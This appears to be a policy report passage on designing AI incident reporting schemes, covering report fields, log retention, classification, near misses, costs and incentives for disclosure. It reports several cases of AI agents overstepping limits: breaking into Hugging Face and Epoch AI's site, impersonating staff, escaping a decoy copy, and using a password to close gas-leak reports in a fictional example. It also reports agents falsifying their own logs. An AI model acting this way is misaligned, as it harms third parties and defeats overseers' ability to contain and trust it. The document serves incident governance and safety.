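A company that tries to serve every purpose with one report will probably send it too late to help the victim, as OpenAI did in Australia. Sending several reports on the same event works better. The draft SAFE scheme, for example, has a quick first report and later updates.

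The form can also be divided into parts. The *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023), from the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Institute for Security and Technology, has three layers. Everyone fills in the first, the second varies with the type of incident, and the third covers additional technical details. The framework advises national authorities to make the third layer optional or specify who must complete it. An appendix explains why an authority would want the information. AI schemes could adopt both the layers and the explanations, and drop any field whose purpose nobody can explain.

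### What to put in the report

Two published templates cover most of what an AI report needs. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists "key components" compiled from AI incident databases and from reporting systems in transport, health care and cybersecurity. Dixon and Frase wrote the list for mandatory reporting, but suggest including the same components as optional fields on voluntary forms. Members of the public would get a shorter form covering what happened, which system was involved and the circumstances.

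*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which Longpre and Appel wrote on behalf of a 2025 paper's 34 authors, describes the other template, the AI Flaw Report. It is for outside researchers who find a flaw. Some fields are filled in automatically when the researcher submits the form, and others are optional.

A useful report identifies the version of the system as well as the product name, because companies update models under the same name. Dixon and Frase want reports to include the documents that describe the system, the model and its data. For an agent, a reader also needs to know which tools it had, what it could access and what instructions it received. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits. With a copy of those instructions, a reader can judge whether the agent's action was "uninstructed", as their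 definition of a control incident requires.

A useful report describes the setting of the incident. Dixon and Frase include the system's purpose, the sector, the location, the start and end dates, and the safeguards already in place. In the Gemini incidents, a contractor's mistakes in setting up the test explained most of what happened.

The most useful accounts of what happened give facts that someone else can check. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, and the disclosure of Anthropic's visa forms shows why. It concerned 20 incomplete applications, filed on a known website in two particular months, so the State Department could look for them in its own records. A statement that a model had "interacted with external services" would have been true but too vague for the department to do that. The Flaw Report also has a field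 for the policy that the flaw violates, which helps when a system has crossed a limit without doing damage.

**Harm and severity.** Dixon and Frase list seven types of harm: physical, environmental, economic, reputational and psychological harm, and harm to the public interest and to human rights. One event can involve several. In their example, a facial recognition system disproportionately misidentifies women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers as likely shoplifters, which can violate people's rights, distress them and cost money. Severity has its own factors, most of which a single score from one to five would hide. They include how many people were exposed, how long the harm lasted, how often it occurred, how it was distributed and whether it can be undone.

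**Detection.** A reader needs to know who noticed the incident, how, and how long after it happened. The CSET list has no separate entry for this, which is a gap because most of the delay in the 2026 cases came before the developer knew anything was wrong.

**Cause.** Dixon and Frase separate technical causes, such as a system failure, from others, such as misuse or weak governance. Companies may find the non-technical causes more embarrassing to report. In November 2026, Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, published an account of agents that had tried to break into a research group's website. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that the firm's account included a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Another company can use that detail to prevent a similar gap by naming a deputy.

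The report should describe what changed to fix the problem, when it changed, and how the fix was tested. Readers can't copy or check a fix described only as "We have taken steps."

A useful report includes the **exposure**, which is the number of runs, users or requests in which the incident could have happened. Without it, nobody can calculate a rate, and a company that runs a billion tasks will look worse than one that runs a thousand. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a model's outputs include statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad result.

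### Keeping the evidence

A report's readers may have questions months later, and the company can answer them only if it kept the records. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" and validating and securing the monitors. For an agent, the evidence would include its instructions, its tool calls, any reasoning it wrote down, the network traffic and the alerts that staff received. Timestamps have to be consistent across these records because investigators may need to compare the records, as the Alibaba team did.

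METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified some records of their own actions, so companies should store logs where the agent can't edit them. The agencies also advise running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, which limits what an agent can leave behind for later. But when the environment is deleted after a test, its logs are lost unless the company has copied them elsewhere.

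There is little agreement on what evidence developers should keep or for how long. California, New York and Illinois all require the developers of the most capable models to report certain safety incidents, but LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep or what investigation should follow. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy research group, recommends that rules specify what data developers preserve and a more reliable way to attribute an agent's actions. *Seeking harmony*, an article on CISA's proposed cyber reporting rules, calls for similar clarity in those rules. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed monitoring and evidence collection as future work. A voluntary scheme could settle on a list sooner,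 since only its members would have to agree.

### One incident, reported twice

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to sort tenants' repair requests, and the agent does something it shouldn't. The landlord might send a voluntary scheme this report:

> In October, an AI tool used in our repairs service behaved unexpectedly and affected a small number of requests. Staff corrected the problem promptly and nobody was hurt. We have taken steps to prevent a recurrence.

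Every sentence may be true, but the scheme can do nothing with the report except add one to a total. Here is the same fictional incident in a usable form:

| Field | What the landlord writes | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Agent built on Marlin 4.1, release of 28 August. It can read email, search shared files and edit the repairs queue | Other customers can check whether they have the same release and tools |
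| Setting | Live use across 9,000 homes. Instructions let the agent sort requests but not close them | See that the agent crossed a limit and wasn't just careless |
| What happened | On 6, 9 and 11 October the agent used a supervisor's password from a shared file to close a gas-leak report as a duplicate | Search other logs for the same sequence |
| Harm and severity | No injuries. Three households waited between one and six days for an engineer, who found one real leak | Put the case ahead of harmless errors |
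| Detection | A tenant phoned again on 12 October. No alarm had gone off | Conclude that similar monitoring would miss it too |
| Logs kept | Instructions, tool calls and login records, held for two years where the agent can't edit them | Ask for the records and check the account |
| Cause | Probably a target for clearing the queue, combined with access to the password. Not confirmed | Test the explanation instead of assuming it |
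| Fix | New password on 12 October. Only staff can now close gas reports. A rerun of 500 random past requests on a test copy produced no closures | Copy the change and judge whether the test was good enough |
| Exposure | Three closures in 40,000 requests between 1 September and 12 October. Staff searched all the logs | Calculate a rate and compare it with other systems |

The last two rows are more informative when read together. Three closures in 40,000 requests is 7.5 per 100,000. At that rate, a rerun of 500 random requests would produce no closures about 96% of the time even if the landlord had fixed nothing, so a clean result would be almost no evidence of a fix. The landlord would do better to rerun gas reports with a password left accessible. If it relied on live results instead, it would need about 40,000 more requests without a closure before the chance of seeing none at the old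 rate fell to 5%.

Three events are also too few for a precise estimate. The usual 95% range is about 1.5 to 22 closures per 100,000 requests. This range assumes the events were independent, which is doubtful because all three involved the same password. A reader could still distinguish this system from one that did the same thing once in every 100 requests.

### What happens after someone presses "send"

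The people running the scheme then have to decide how urgent the report is. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses. But they list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each company has to devise its own.

AI models could help sort reports, but they may underrate incidents in which one harmful action leads to a worse one. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for what tool-using agents do and tests whether three AI models can apply it from a record of the agent's actions. Each model gave the reference score more than 85% of the time, and their agreement with one another was 0.91 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But all three underrated every case at level 6, where a later step escalates an earlier harmful action. They scored these cases as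 level 4 because they looked only at the worst single action. An automated sorter with that flaw would handle routine cases well but put some of the worst ones too far down the queue, so a person should read any report in which one action built on another.

The report also has to reach everyone who can act on it. In the landlord's case, that includes the model's developer and other businesses that use it. Longpre and Appel observe that researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw, although similar systems often share it. They propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to the affected developers, data providers and others in the supply chain. They also criticise the many companies that offer only an email address, because it doesn't let a researcher report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and repairs the flaw.

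That conversation matters because first reports are rarely complete. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, points out that officials may have technical questions about a cyberattack that only the victim can answer and that newspaper reports won't cover. A scheme's analyst might phone the landlord to ask whether the agent had used the password for anything else. Dixon and Frase go further and propose an independent agency to investigate what isn't apparent when the report arrives.

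The analyst should also look for similar cases. One closed gas report looks like a landlord's mistake, but five from different businesses that use the same model would suggest a problem with the model or with its developer's setup instructions.

Finally, someone has to check that the failure was fixed. GovAI recommends that developers submit plans for fixing failures, that someone follow up to make sure the plans are carried out, and that the industry share the lessons. The follow-up is easy to skip, and most of the railroads that Multer and colleagues studied skipped it. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. That advice would have applied to OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests in July, days before its agents reached Hugging Face.

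The scheme should tell the landlord what came of the report, even if nothing did, because staff who never hear back have little reason to fill in nine fields next time.

### Would two people classify it the same way?

Grouping cases and counting trends both depend on consistent labels. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies that classify why an incident occurred from those that classify the harm it did, and suggests that using several may help because they cover different aspects. The landlord's case would go under "physical harm" in a taxonomy of harms and perhaps "excessive access" in a taxonomy of causes. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, propose a much coarser division for NIST's work, between attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. This division is easier to apply but gives less detail about each incident.

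Researchers have run a few small tests of whether people agree, with very different results.

In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the authors labelled five AI security incidents. Their labels overlapped by 0.71 on average, measured as the number of labels they shared divided by the number that any of them used. They disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background. ChatGPT's overlap with the three coders was about 0.55, though today's models are far more capable than the one available then.

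A larger test produced less agreement. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people separately labelled how organisations had responded to 300 incidents, and chose identical sets of labels for only 81 of them, or 27%. This measure is strict, because records in the main collection had nearly four labels each on average and a single difference counts as a mismatch. A language model's labels exactly matched one person's on 48% of the records and the other's on 55%. The model agreed with each person more often than they agreed with each other, so its labelling was consistent, though not necessarily correct.

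*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and an engineer at Meta agreed on how to classify all 20 incidents they compared, including those the engineer considered ambiguous, such as invented legal citations, which could count as a model error or a legal liability. This shows that two experts can agree when applying a small set of clear categories, but 20 cases and one outside annotator can't show much more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also reports complete agreement, between one person and a language model, but doesn't rely on it because the person might have seen the model's labels.

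Some of the disagreement comes from the reports themselves. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) warned that public accounts may contain too little technical information to classify a cause. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) found that most of its 6,639 incidents, which came from software vulnerability databases, read like engineering notes, while the 342 from the AIAAIC Repository read like journalism. Its counts for the AIAAIC incidents are less reliable.

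*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) found that guiding questions reduced the variation between annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experience to the task. That is why the CSET taxonomy used there has annotators record their reasons and the passages they relied on. Every reporting scheme should do the same, so that somebody can reclassify old cases when the categories change. Schemes should also be slow to announce a trend in harms when the apparent change could come from a new annotator.

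### Are near misses worth collecting?

Dixon and Frase want near misses reported because they differ from incidents only in their outcome. A self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction has failed in the same way as one that runs a stop sign and hits somebody. A near miss may also show what prevented the harm, which a company can then strengthen.

The Trajectory Labs case is a good example of a near miss, at least if the term means that harm was close but didn't happen. According to Neely, the firm gave agents an impossible task in October 2026 and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for answers that didn't exist. While there, they attempted a common form of database attack and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they realised it was a copy and twice found their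 way back to the real one, but nobody was harmed.

Other evaluators could learn from this case that a decoy website may fail to contain an agent that can still reach the internet. The case also supports what METR concluded about Hugging Face, where many of the agents' tasks were impossible as set. The two cases are a good reason to check for impossible tasks before a test begins, though they don't prove that such tasks cause break-ins.

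The main objection is the volume of reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that overly broad or ambiguous reporting requirements can discourage people from taking part or overwhelm a system with poor data. They would make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and leave the rest to voluntary schemes. That protects the mandatory system, but the voluntary schemes still have to handle whatever reports they receive.

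The number of harmless incidents a scheme should expect for each harmful one depends on what counts as harm. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from medicine of up to 300 near misses for every harm event, but this is an upper limit and not a sound basis for planning. In the hospital MRI figures they also cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no injury and about 18% caused a minor one, which is between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one. Serious injuries made up under 1% of reports, so counting only those as harm raises the ratio above 80 to one. A scheme that received 50 reports of harm a year would get roughly 225 harmless cases at the lowest of these ratios and 15,000 at 300 to one.

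The number 300 also appears in an older estimate from industrial safety. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 similar accidents caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. His original records are no longer available, so nobody can check the estimate. Even if it was right for factories in the 1920s, there is no reason to expect the same ratio for AI agents. A firewall may block an agent's connections thousands of times in an afternoon, and the ratio would depend almost entirely on whether each attempt counted as a near miss.

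Even if such ratios were accurate, they wouldn't support some of the conclusions people draw from them. Preventing 300 harmless events doesn't necessarily prevent a serious one, because the two may have different causes. A hospital could eliminate every minor scheduling error in its MRI department without making it less likely that somebody brings a metal object near the magnet.

The case for near-miss reports rests on what individual reports contain, so a scheme can be selective about which near misses need a full report. It could ask for one when an agent gets past a safeguard, when only luck prevented serious harm, or when the agent did something its operators had not seen before. For other near misses, a monthly count and the number of runs would be enough. Under that rule, a blocked connection would only be counted, but the scheme would have asked for a full report the first time Trajectory's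 agents left the copy and returned to the live site.

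## What does reporting cost, and when is it worth the money?

Reporting an incident costs money for both the company that files the report and the scheme that receives it. The company has to notice the event, investigate it, write it up, have lawyers check the text and perhaps send versions to several agencies. The scheme has to pay people to read and sort reports, keep them secure and publish the lessons. Lawsuits and lost customers may cost the company more than any of this, but they depend on what others do with the report.

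The cost of reporting includes only work that a company would not otherwise have done. This distinction matters more for AI than for cybersecurity. A business that finds hackers in its network has to investigate anyway to get them out. An AI developer whose agent has broken into somebody else's network may have suffered no damage and have no pressing reason to investigate. If it searches its old records mainly so that it can tell victims, the search is part of the cost of reporting.

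Two figures give a rough idea of the costs for AI. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied on about $400,000 in computing credits, but that incident was unusually large and the figure excludes OpenAI's staff time. Croxton and colleagues estimate that running their federal Hub would cost $10–25 million a year, though the estimate is untested.

### What a cyber report costs

The US government has estimated the cost of a similar duty in much more detail. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) instructs CISA to write a rule requiring organisations such as power companies, hospitals and banks to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In its draft rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), CISA expected 316,244 organisations to file about 210,500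 reports between 2026 and 2033. It put the total cost from 2023 to 2033 at $2.6 billion.

| Cost | What CISA assumed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule and finding that it doesn't apply | 12.9 million organisations, about 16 minutes each | $432 million |
| Reading the rule and learning how to comply | 316,244 organisations, 13 hours each, then 30 minutes a year | $624 million |
| Keeping records | Six hours of work per report, plus $1,000 a year for storage for two years | $306 million |
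| Writing reports | Three hours for a first report, 7.5 for a follow-up | $79 million |
| Help desk calls and enforcement | One ten-minute call per report, and a few subpoenas a year | $4 million |
| Government staff and systems | $115.9 million in a normal year | $1,175 million |

Writing the reports makes up only 3% of the total cost. A first report costs about $260 in staff time, and storing the evidence costs far more than describing it. Almost three quarters of industry's costs would come from reading the rule.

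A voluntary scheme avoids most of that reading, because companies don't need lawyers to check whether they have to report. Without it, industry's cost comes to about $1,850 per report. The government would spend about $4,400 per report in a normal year, though that budget also pays for threat analysis and early warnings.

CISA presents these figures as uncertain. It had no comparable programme to draw on, so it assumed that 5% of the organisations would report an incident each year, and also tried 2% and 10%. The estimate leaves out the cost of detecting an incident and finding its cause, presumably because a hacked company would do both anyway, but that assumption wouldn't be safe for an AI scheme.

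Reports on transport cost much less. NASA pays about $3 million a year in contract costs to process reports for each of its two schemes. It expects the aviation scheme to receive about 126,000 reports a year, or $24 each, and the railroad scheme to receive 4,000, or $750 each. Most of that difference comes from spreading the same budget over fewer reports, though some probably reflects how closely analysts read each one. NASA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes of the reporter's time, worth about $26 on average.

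An AI scheme would probably be more like the railroads' than aviation's. At 500 reports a year, the Hub's proposed budget would have been $20,000 to $50,000 per report.

### One incident, several reports

CIRCIA's cost is still a forecast, because the rule has not taken effect. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. According to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), such a review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until the end of December. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the final text isn't public, so the costs may still change. Until the rule takes effect, only federal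 civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

Many of the comments on the draft asked CISA to align it with rules that companies already have to follow. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations, 80 of which had the same kind of reporting requirement as another. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the total includes 48 requirements to report incidents, from 27 agencies. Fifteen such rules may apply in financial services alone.

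A financial firm might have to report one incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours and to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. Each agency defines a reportable incident differently. The example comes from a GAO panel described in Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). The panel had only six members, all from industry, and Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, warns against treating their views as those of a whole sector. It also notes that only two of the 19 regulations that GAO assigns to energy require incident reports, so counting regulations overstates how many reports a company must file.

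CISA's draft could reduce some duplicate reporting by letting a company skip the CIRCIA report if it had already given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. But this would apply only where CISA had signed an agreement with that agency, and CISA couldn't estimate the savings. About 72,000 of the organisations that CIRCIA would cover are defence contractors that already report to the Defense Department (Poireault, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2026), so one good agreement could remove a lot of duplication. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

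If a form takes three hours, deciding which definitions the event meets and which deadlines have started is probably harder and more expensive than filling in three forms. The same people have to make these decisions while they are trying to stop an attack.

AI developers could soon have the same problem, since they already face reporting laws in three states and a federal request for notification. A voluntary scheme with its own form and definition of an incident would make it worse.

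### A break-even test

A break-even test asks how much good a scheme would have to do to cover its costs. In a simple version, a scheme pays for itself if

**N × p × q × H > F + N × c**

where:

- N is the number of reports a year
- p is the share of reports that contain a new lesson
- q is the chance that a new lesson averts an incident
- H is the harm that an averted incident would have caused
- F is the scheme's fixed cost per year
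- c is the cost of each report, to the reporter and the scheme together.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a scheme has fixed costs of $5 million a year and receives 500 reports a year, each costing $20,000. The total cost is $15 million a year. If 5% of the reports contain a new lesson, and each lesson has a 10% chance of averting an incident, the 25 lessons would avert an average of 2.5 incidents a year. The scheme would break even if those incidents would have caused an average of $6 million of harm each.

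Changing one figure at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change | Incidents averted | Yearly cost | Harm needed per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | $15 million | $6 million |
| New lesson in 10% of reports | 5 | $15 million | $3 million |
| New lesson in 1% of reports | 0.5 | $15 million | $30 million |
| Each report costs $10,000 | 2.5 | $10 million | $4 million |
| Each report costs $40,000 | 2.5 | $25 million | $10 million |
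| Reports cost nothing | 2.5 | $5 million | $2 million |
| Only 50 reports | 0.25 | $6 million | $24 million |

The share of reports that contain a new lesson matters most. If that share were 1% instead of 5%, incidents would have to be five times as harmful for the scheme to break even. Making reports free would only reduce the break-even point to $2 million. The chance that a lesson averts an incident has the same effect in the formula as the share of reports with a new lesson. Cheaper reports could therefore leave a scheme worse off, for example if halving the cost of a report made reports so vague that fewer than 3.3% of them contained a new lesson.

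Whether $6 million is a lot depends on which incidents the scheme averts. In a study of 1,893 cyber incidents with known losses, cited by CISA, the typical loss was about $266,000, but the average was over $25 million because a few incidents were extremely expensive. A scheme would pass the test if it averted a representative mix of these incidents, but would fall well short if it averted only typical ones. Losses from AI incidents may vary even more. The 20 visa forms that Anthropic's model submitted seem to have cost the State Department very little.

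CISA asked for comments on doing a break-even test for CIRCIA but did not carry one out. Its published figures allow a rough one. Spread over the period, the rule would cost about $245 million a year. To break even, it would have to avert about five incidents a year if each would have cost $52 million, or about 920 if each would have cost $266,000. CISA thought $52 million might be more representative, since only substantial incidents would be reportable. That figure makes the agency's own rule easier to justify, because 95% of the incidents in the study cost less.

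The Congressional Research Service's *CIRCIA* compares the $2.6 billion cost with an estimate that cybercrime would cost the United States over $450 billion in 2024. Whether the rule is worth the money depends on how much of that $450 billion the reports would prevent. The comparison doesn't show this, and it would make almost any rule look cheap.

The formula leaves out the money companies spend to act on a lesson, which should be subtracted from the harm averted. It also leaves out the value of a report that tells a victim about a break-in but contains no new lesson. OpenAI's email to Services Australia might have been worth sending even if every other AI company already knew how that kind of break-in happens.

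### What a pilot could measure

Nobody can estimate p and q for AI with any confidence. The share of reports with new lessons depends on how many failures have a common cause and how much other companies already know. In aviation, NASA has sent about one alert for every 280 reports, though this understates what people learn, because they also learn from its bulletin and database. If AI reports led to new lessons that rarely, then with the invented costs above, each averted incident would have to be worth about $85 million to justify the expense. NASA can afford such a low rate because an aviation report costs about $50, including the reporter's time. AI reports may contain new lessons much more often, because the field is young and agents keep failing in unfamiliar ways.

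The chance that a lesson averts an incident is harder to measure, because nobody sees the incidents that don't happen. If there would otherwise be 50 serious incidents a year, random variation would typically move that count by about seven from one year to the next, which would hide a drop of 2.5.

A pilot could still narrow the range. To estimate the cost of a report, participants could log the hours they spent on it and separate out the work they would have done anyway. To estimate p, two reviewers could independently judge whether each report contained anything that was in neither the scheme's files nor public sources. The pilot would need to be fairly large. If three of its first 50 reports contained a new lesson, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%, which would put the break-even harm in the example between about $2 million and $15 million.

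To estimate q, the pilot could measure the steps that lead to an averted incident. After each alert, it could ask how many recipients checked their systems, how many found the same weakness and how many fixed it. AI has an advantage over aviation because a company can often rerun the scenario that went wrong and see whether its own agent now behaves differently. For lessons that aren't urgent, the scheme could send the alert to a random half of its members a month early and compare the two groups.

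Cybersecurity has a precedent for this kind of measurement. Bitsight, a security company whose study CISA cites, found that a software vulnerability was about 4.7 times as likely to be fixed quickly if CISA had warned about it. The figure was 2.7 times for vulnerabilities that got sustained attention on social media. That is encouraging, although CISA may choose to warn about vulnerabilities that companies would have hurried to fix anyway. Random assignment would solve that problem, but it still wouldn't show how many of the repaired weaknesses would have led to an incident, so somebody would have to estimate that.

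### Ways to make reporting cheaper

**Raising the threshold** is the most obvious way to save money. An extra report is worth having if p × q × H is greater than c for that report. If averting an incident is worth $6 million, an ordinary report in the example is worth $30,000, which justifies spending $20,000 on it. A routine near miss with a 0.5% chance of containing a new lesson would be worth $3,000, which is more than enough to justify a line in a monthly count but not a full report. The threshold also has to be clear, because it is expensive for millions of organisations to work out whether a rule applies to them, as CISA's estimate shows.

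**A short first report** saves money if the scheme asks for a full report only when the first one looks interesting. Suppose all 500 reporters spend $2,000 on a first report and the scheme asks 100 of them for a follow-up costing $20,000. Reports then cost $3 million in total instead of $10 million. If the scheme's staff choose well and keep 20 of the 25 lessons, each averted incident needs to be worth only $4 million for the scheme to break even. If they choose no better than chance, they keep five lessons and the figure rises to $16 million. So most of the saving depends on staff who can recognise an interesting report from a few lines. Short first reports would save less under CIRCIA, because CISA expects about half of incident reports to need a follow-up and expects each follow-up to take longer than the first report.

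**One common form** would cut duplicate work. In a small example from Ampyx Cyber, power utilities can use an Energy Department form to make reports required by a separate grid security standard. The two have different thresholds, so a utility saves some typing but still has to decide whether each rule applies. Companies on an earlier GAO panel complained about similar differences in detail, timing and thresholds. AI schemes are new enough that they could still share definitions as well as fields, which would save more work than sharing a form.

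**Automated logging** is promising because AI agents already leave detailed records. Software could fill in the model's version, tools, instructions and the times of its actions, leaving staff to write only the parts that need judgement, such as the cause and the fix. Airlines already do something similar when they forward reports from their own systems to NASA. In public comments on NASA's filing, some people wanted AI to help process reports, but one commenter warned that automation would damage safety unless it could guarantee that reports stayed anonymous and untraceable.

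Companies also have to pay to store logs. CISA assumed that an average cyber incident produces four terabytes of data, and calculated that keeping the data for six months instead of two years would save industry about $20 million a year. It rejected the shorter period because investigators sometimes discover much later what they need to look for. AI companies should probably accept the storage cost too. It is about $1,000 a year per incident, which is small compared with what METR's investigation used, and investigators may find nothing without logs.

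### What about catastrophes?

Many people who want AI incident reporting worry about a disaster far worse than anything in the figures above. They can object that a break-even test is useless for judging schemes meant to avert one. If the test includes a disaster that could kill millions of people or do trillions of dollars of damage, even a tiny chance of averting it would justify almost any scheme, and nobody can say how tiny the chance is. If the test leaves such disasters out, it omits the main reason for having the scheme.

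The objection holds for the simple version of the test. Even in the cyber data, the most expensive 5% of incidents cost between $52 million and $12 billion each, so a scheme could fail the test for years and then pay for itself many times over by averting one of them. But the White House budget office recommends a standard method for rare disasters, which the Department of Homeland Security has used for terrorist attacks. The analyst calculates how much a scheme would have to reduce the chance of a disaster to justify its cost, instead of estimating how much it does reduce it.

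If the invented scheme costs $15 million a year and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $100 billion, it breaks even by lowering the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.015 percentage points, or about one in 6,700. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is one in 100 would have to believe that the scheme removes 1.5% of the risk, which seems plausible. Someone who thinks it is one in 1,000 would have to believe that the scheme removes 15%, which is a lot to expect from incident reporting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom CISA quotes, calls this a conditional justification. It requires people to state what they would have to believe for the scheme to be worthwhile, but it doesn't settle whether they are right.

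Almost any safety measure would break even if the disaster it might prevent were large enough, so it is fairer to compare the reporting scheme with other uses of the same money. If spending $15 million on testing or securing models would reduce the risk more, the scheme is a poor choice even though it breaks even. Reports can help prevent a disaster only if smaller events share its causes, and they may not, as with near misses in hospitals. A pilot could check this by recording how many of its reports involve behaviour that could plausibly lead to a disaster, such as agents escaping their limits or falsifying their logs, and how many involve ordinary mistakes.

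## What would persuade a company to report against its own interest?

When a company reports an AI incident, other companies get most of the benefit while the reporter takes on most of the risk. It may face lawsuits, regulators' questions, bad press and rivals who now know more about its technology. Hoefer points out that a candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. The most useful reports are also the riskiest to write, because a plaintiff or prosecutor would find those details as valuable as another engineer would.

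A company that considers only its own interest will report if

**b + d × P > L + R + c**

where:

- b is the company's own benefit from reporting, such as help from the victim
- d is the chance that somebody will find out anyway
- P is the penalty for having hidden the incident, including any lawsuits that follow its discovery
- L is the legal exposure that reporting creates
- R is the loss of reputation, including any advantage to rivals
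- c is the effort of reporting.

In an invented example, d = 0.2 and the other values, in millions of dollars, are b = 1, P = 30, L = 6, R = 3 and c = 1. The left side of the inequality is 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 and the right side is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so the company doesn't report. This would be true even if its report saved other companies $100 million, because the inequality doesn't include their savings.

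If the chance of discovery, d, rises to 0.4, the left side becomes 13 and the company reports. It also reports if a law removes its legal exposure, L, because the right side falls to 4. The decision changes at a 30% chance of discovery or a legal exposure of $3 million. Shortening the form would not change the company's decision, because even if reporting were free, the left side would be 7 and the right side 9.

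The model fits OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face, where d was close to 1. It fits the reports on the Medicare breach and the visa forms less well, because d was apparently low. The companies may have expected journalists to keep investigating, or their staff may have thought that the victims deserved to know. The model is more useful for working out what might persuade a company without such motives to report.

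### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces L. The best-known example is the aviation waiver, but environmental law has a closer model for companies, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests borrowing from it. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives most or all of the punitive part of a fine under its audit policy if a company discloses its own violation within 21 days, repairs the damage and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The company has to come forward before a regulator or outsider would probably have found the violation. The agency can still recover what the company gained from the violation, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

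The agency can waive only its own penalties, so injured people may still sue. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. That plan would have the same gap. If regulators account for $2 million of the $6 million in the example, the company would still keep quiet, because reporting would cost it $8 million and silence $7 million. US agencies also can't protect a company from foreign regulators, which would have mattered to OpenAI in Australia.

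### Confidentiality and privilege

Another approach lets people sue but stops them from using the report. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, US hospitals can send their analyses of mistakes to certified patient safety organisations. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses or use them in court, with narrow exceptions, including for some criminal cases. Injured patients can still use their medical records to prove what happened. An AI version could protect a company's analysis of why its agent broke into a server while leaving the agent's logs available to the server's owner.

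Mandatory reporting rules can weaken this protection. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that the 2005 act didn't cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. Some states already require AI incident reports, so Congress would have to say whether a voluntary report on the same event stayed privileged.

Privilege also can't get an incident reported if nobody recognises it. Hospitals were still missing about half of harm events in October 2018, 13 years after Congress passed the patient-safety law.

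### The 2015 cyber law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers broader protection for a narrower kind of information. It covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning technical signs of an attack, and defensive measures. U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) bars lawsuits against a private company for sharing them under the act's rules. Other parts of the act, also in the U.S. Code, add several protections:

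- Competitors can exchange the information without breaking antitrust law.
- Officials must withhold it from people who request it under freedom-of-information laws.
- A company that gives it to the government keeps its legal privileges and trade-secret protection.
- Governments can't use it to regulate a company's "lawful activities", though it may inform new cybersecurity rules.

These terms offer much less to a company whose own agent attacked someone than to a company that was attacked. A break-in may not be a lawful activity, and the act lets the government use shared information to prosecute computer fraud. The bar on lawsuits covers the sharing itself, so it wouldn't stop Hugging Face from suing OpenAI over the break-in.

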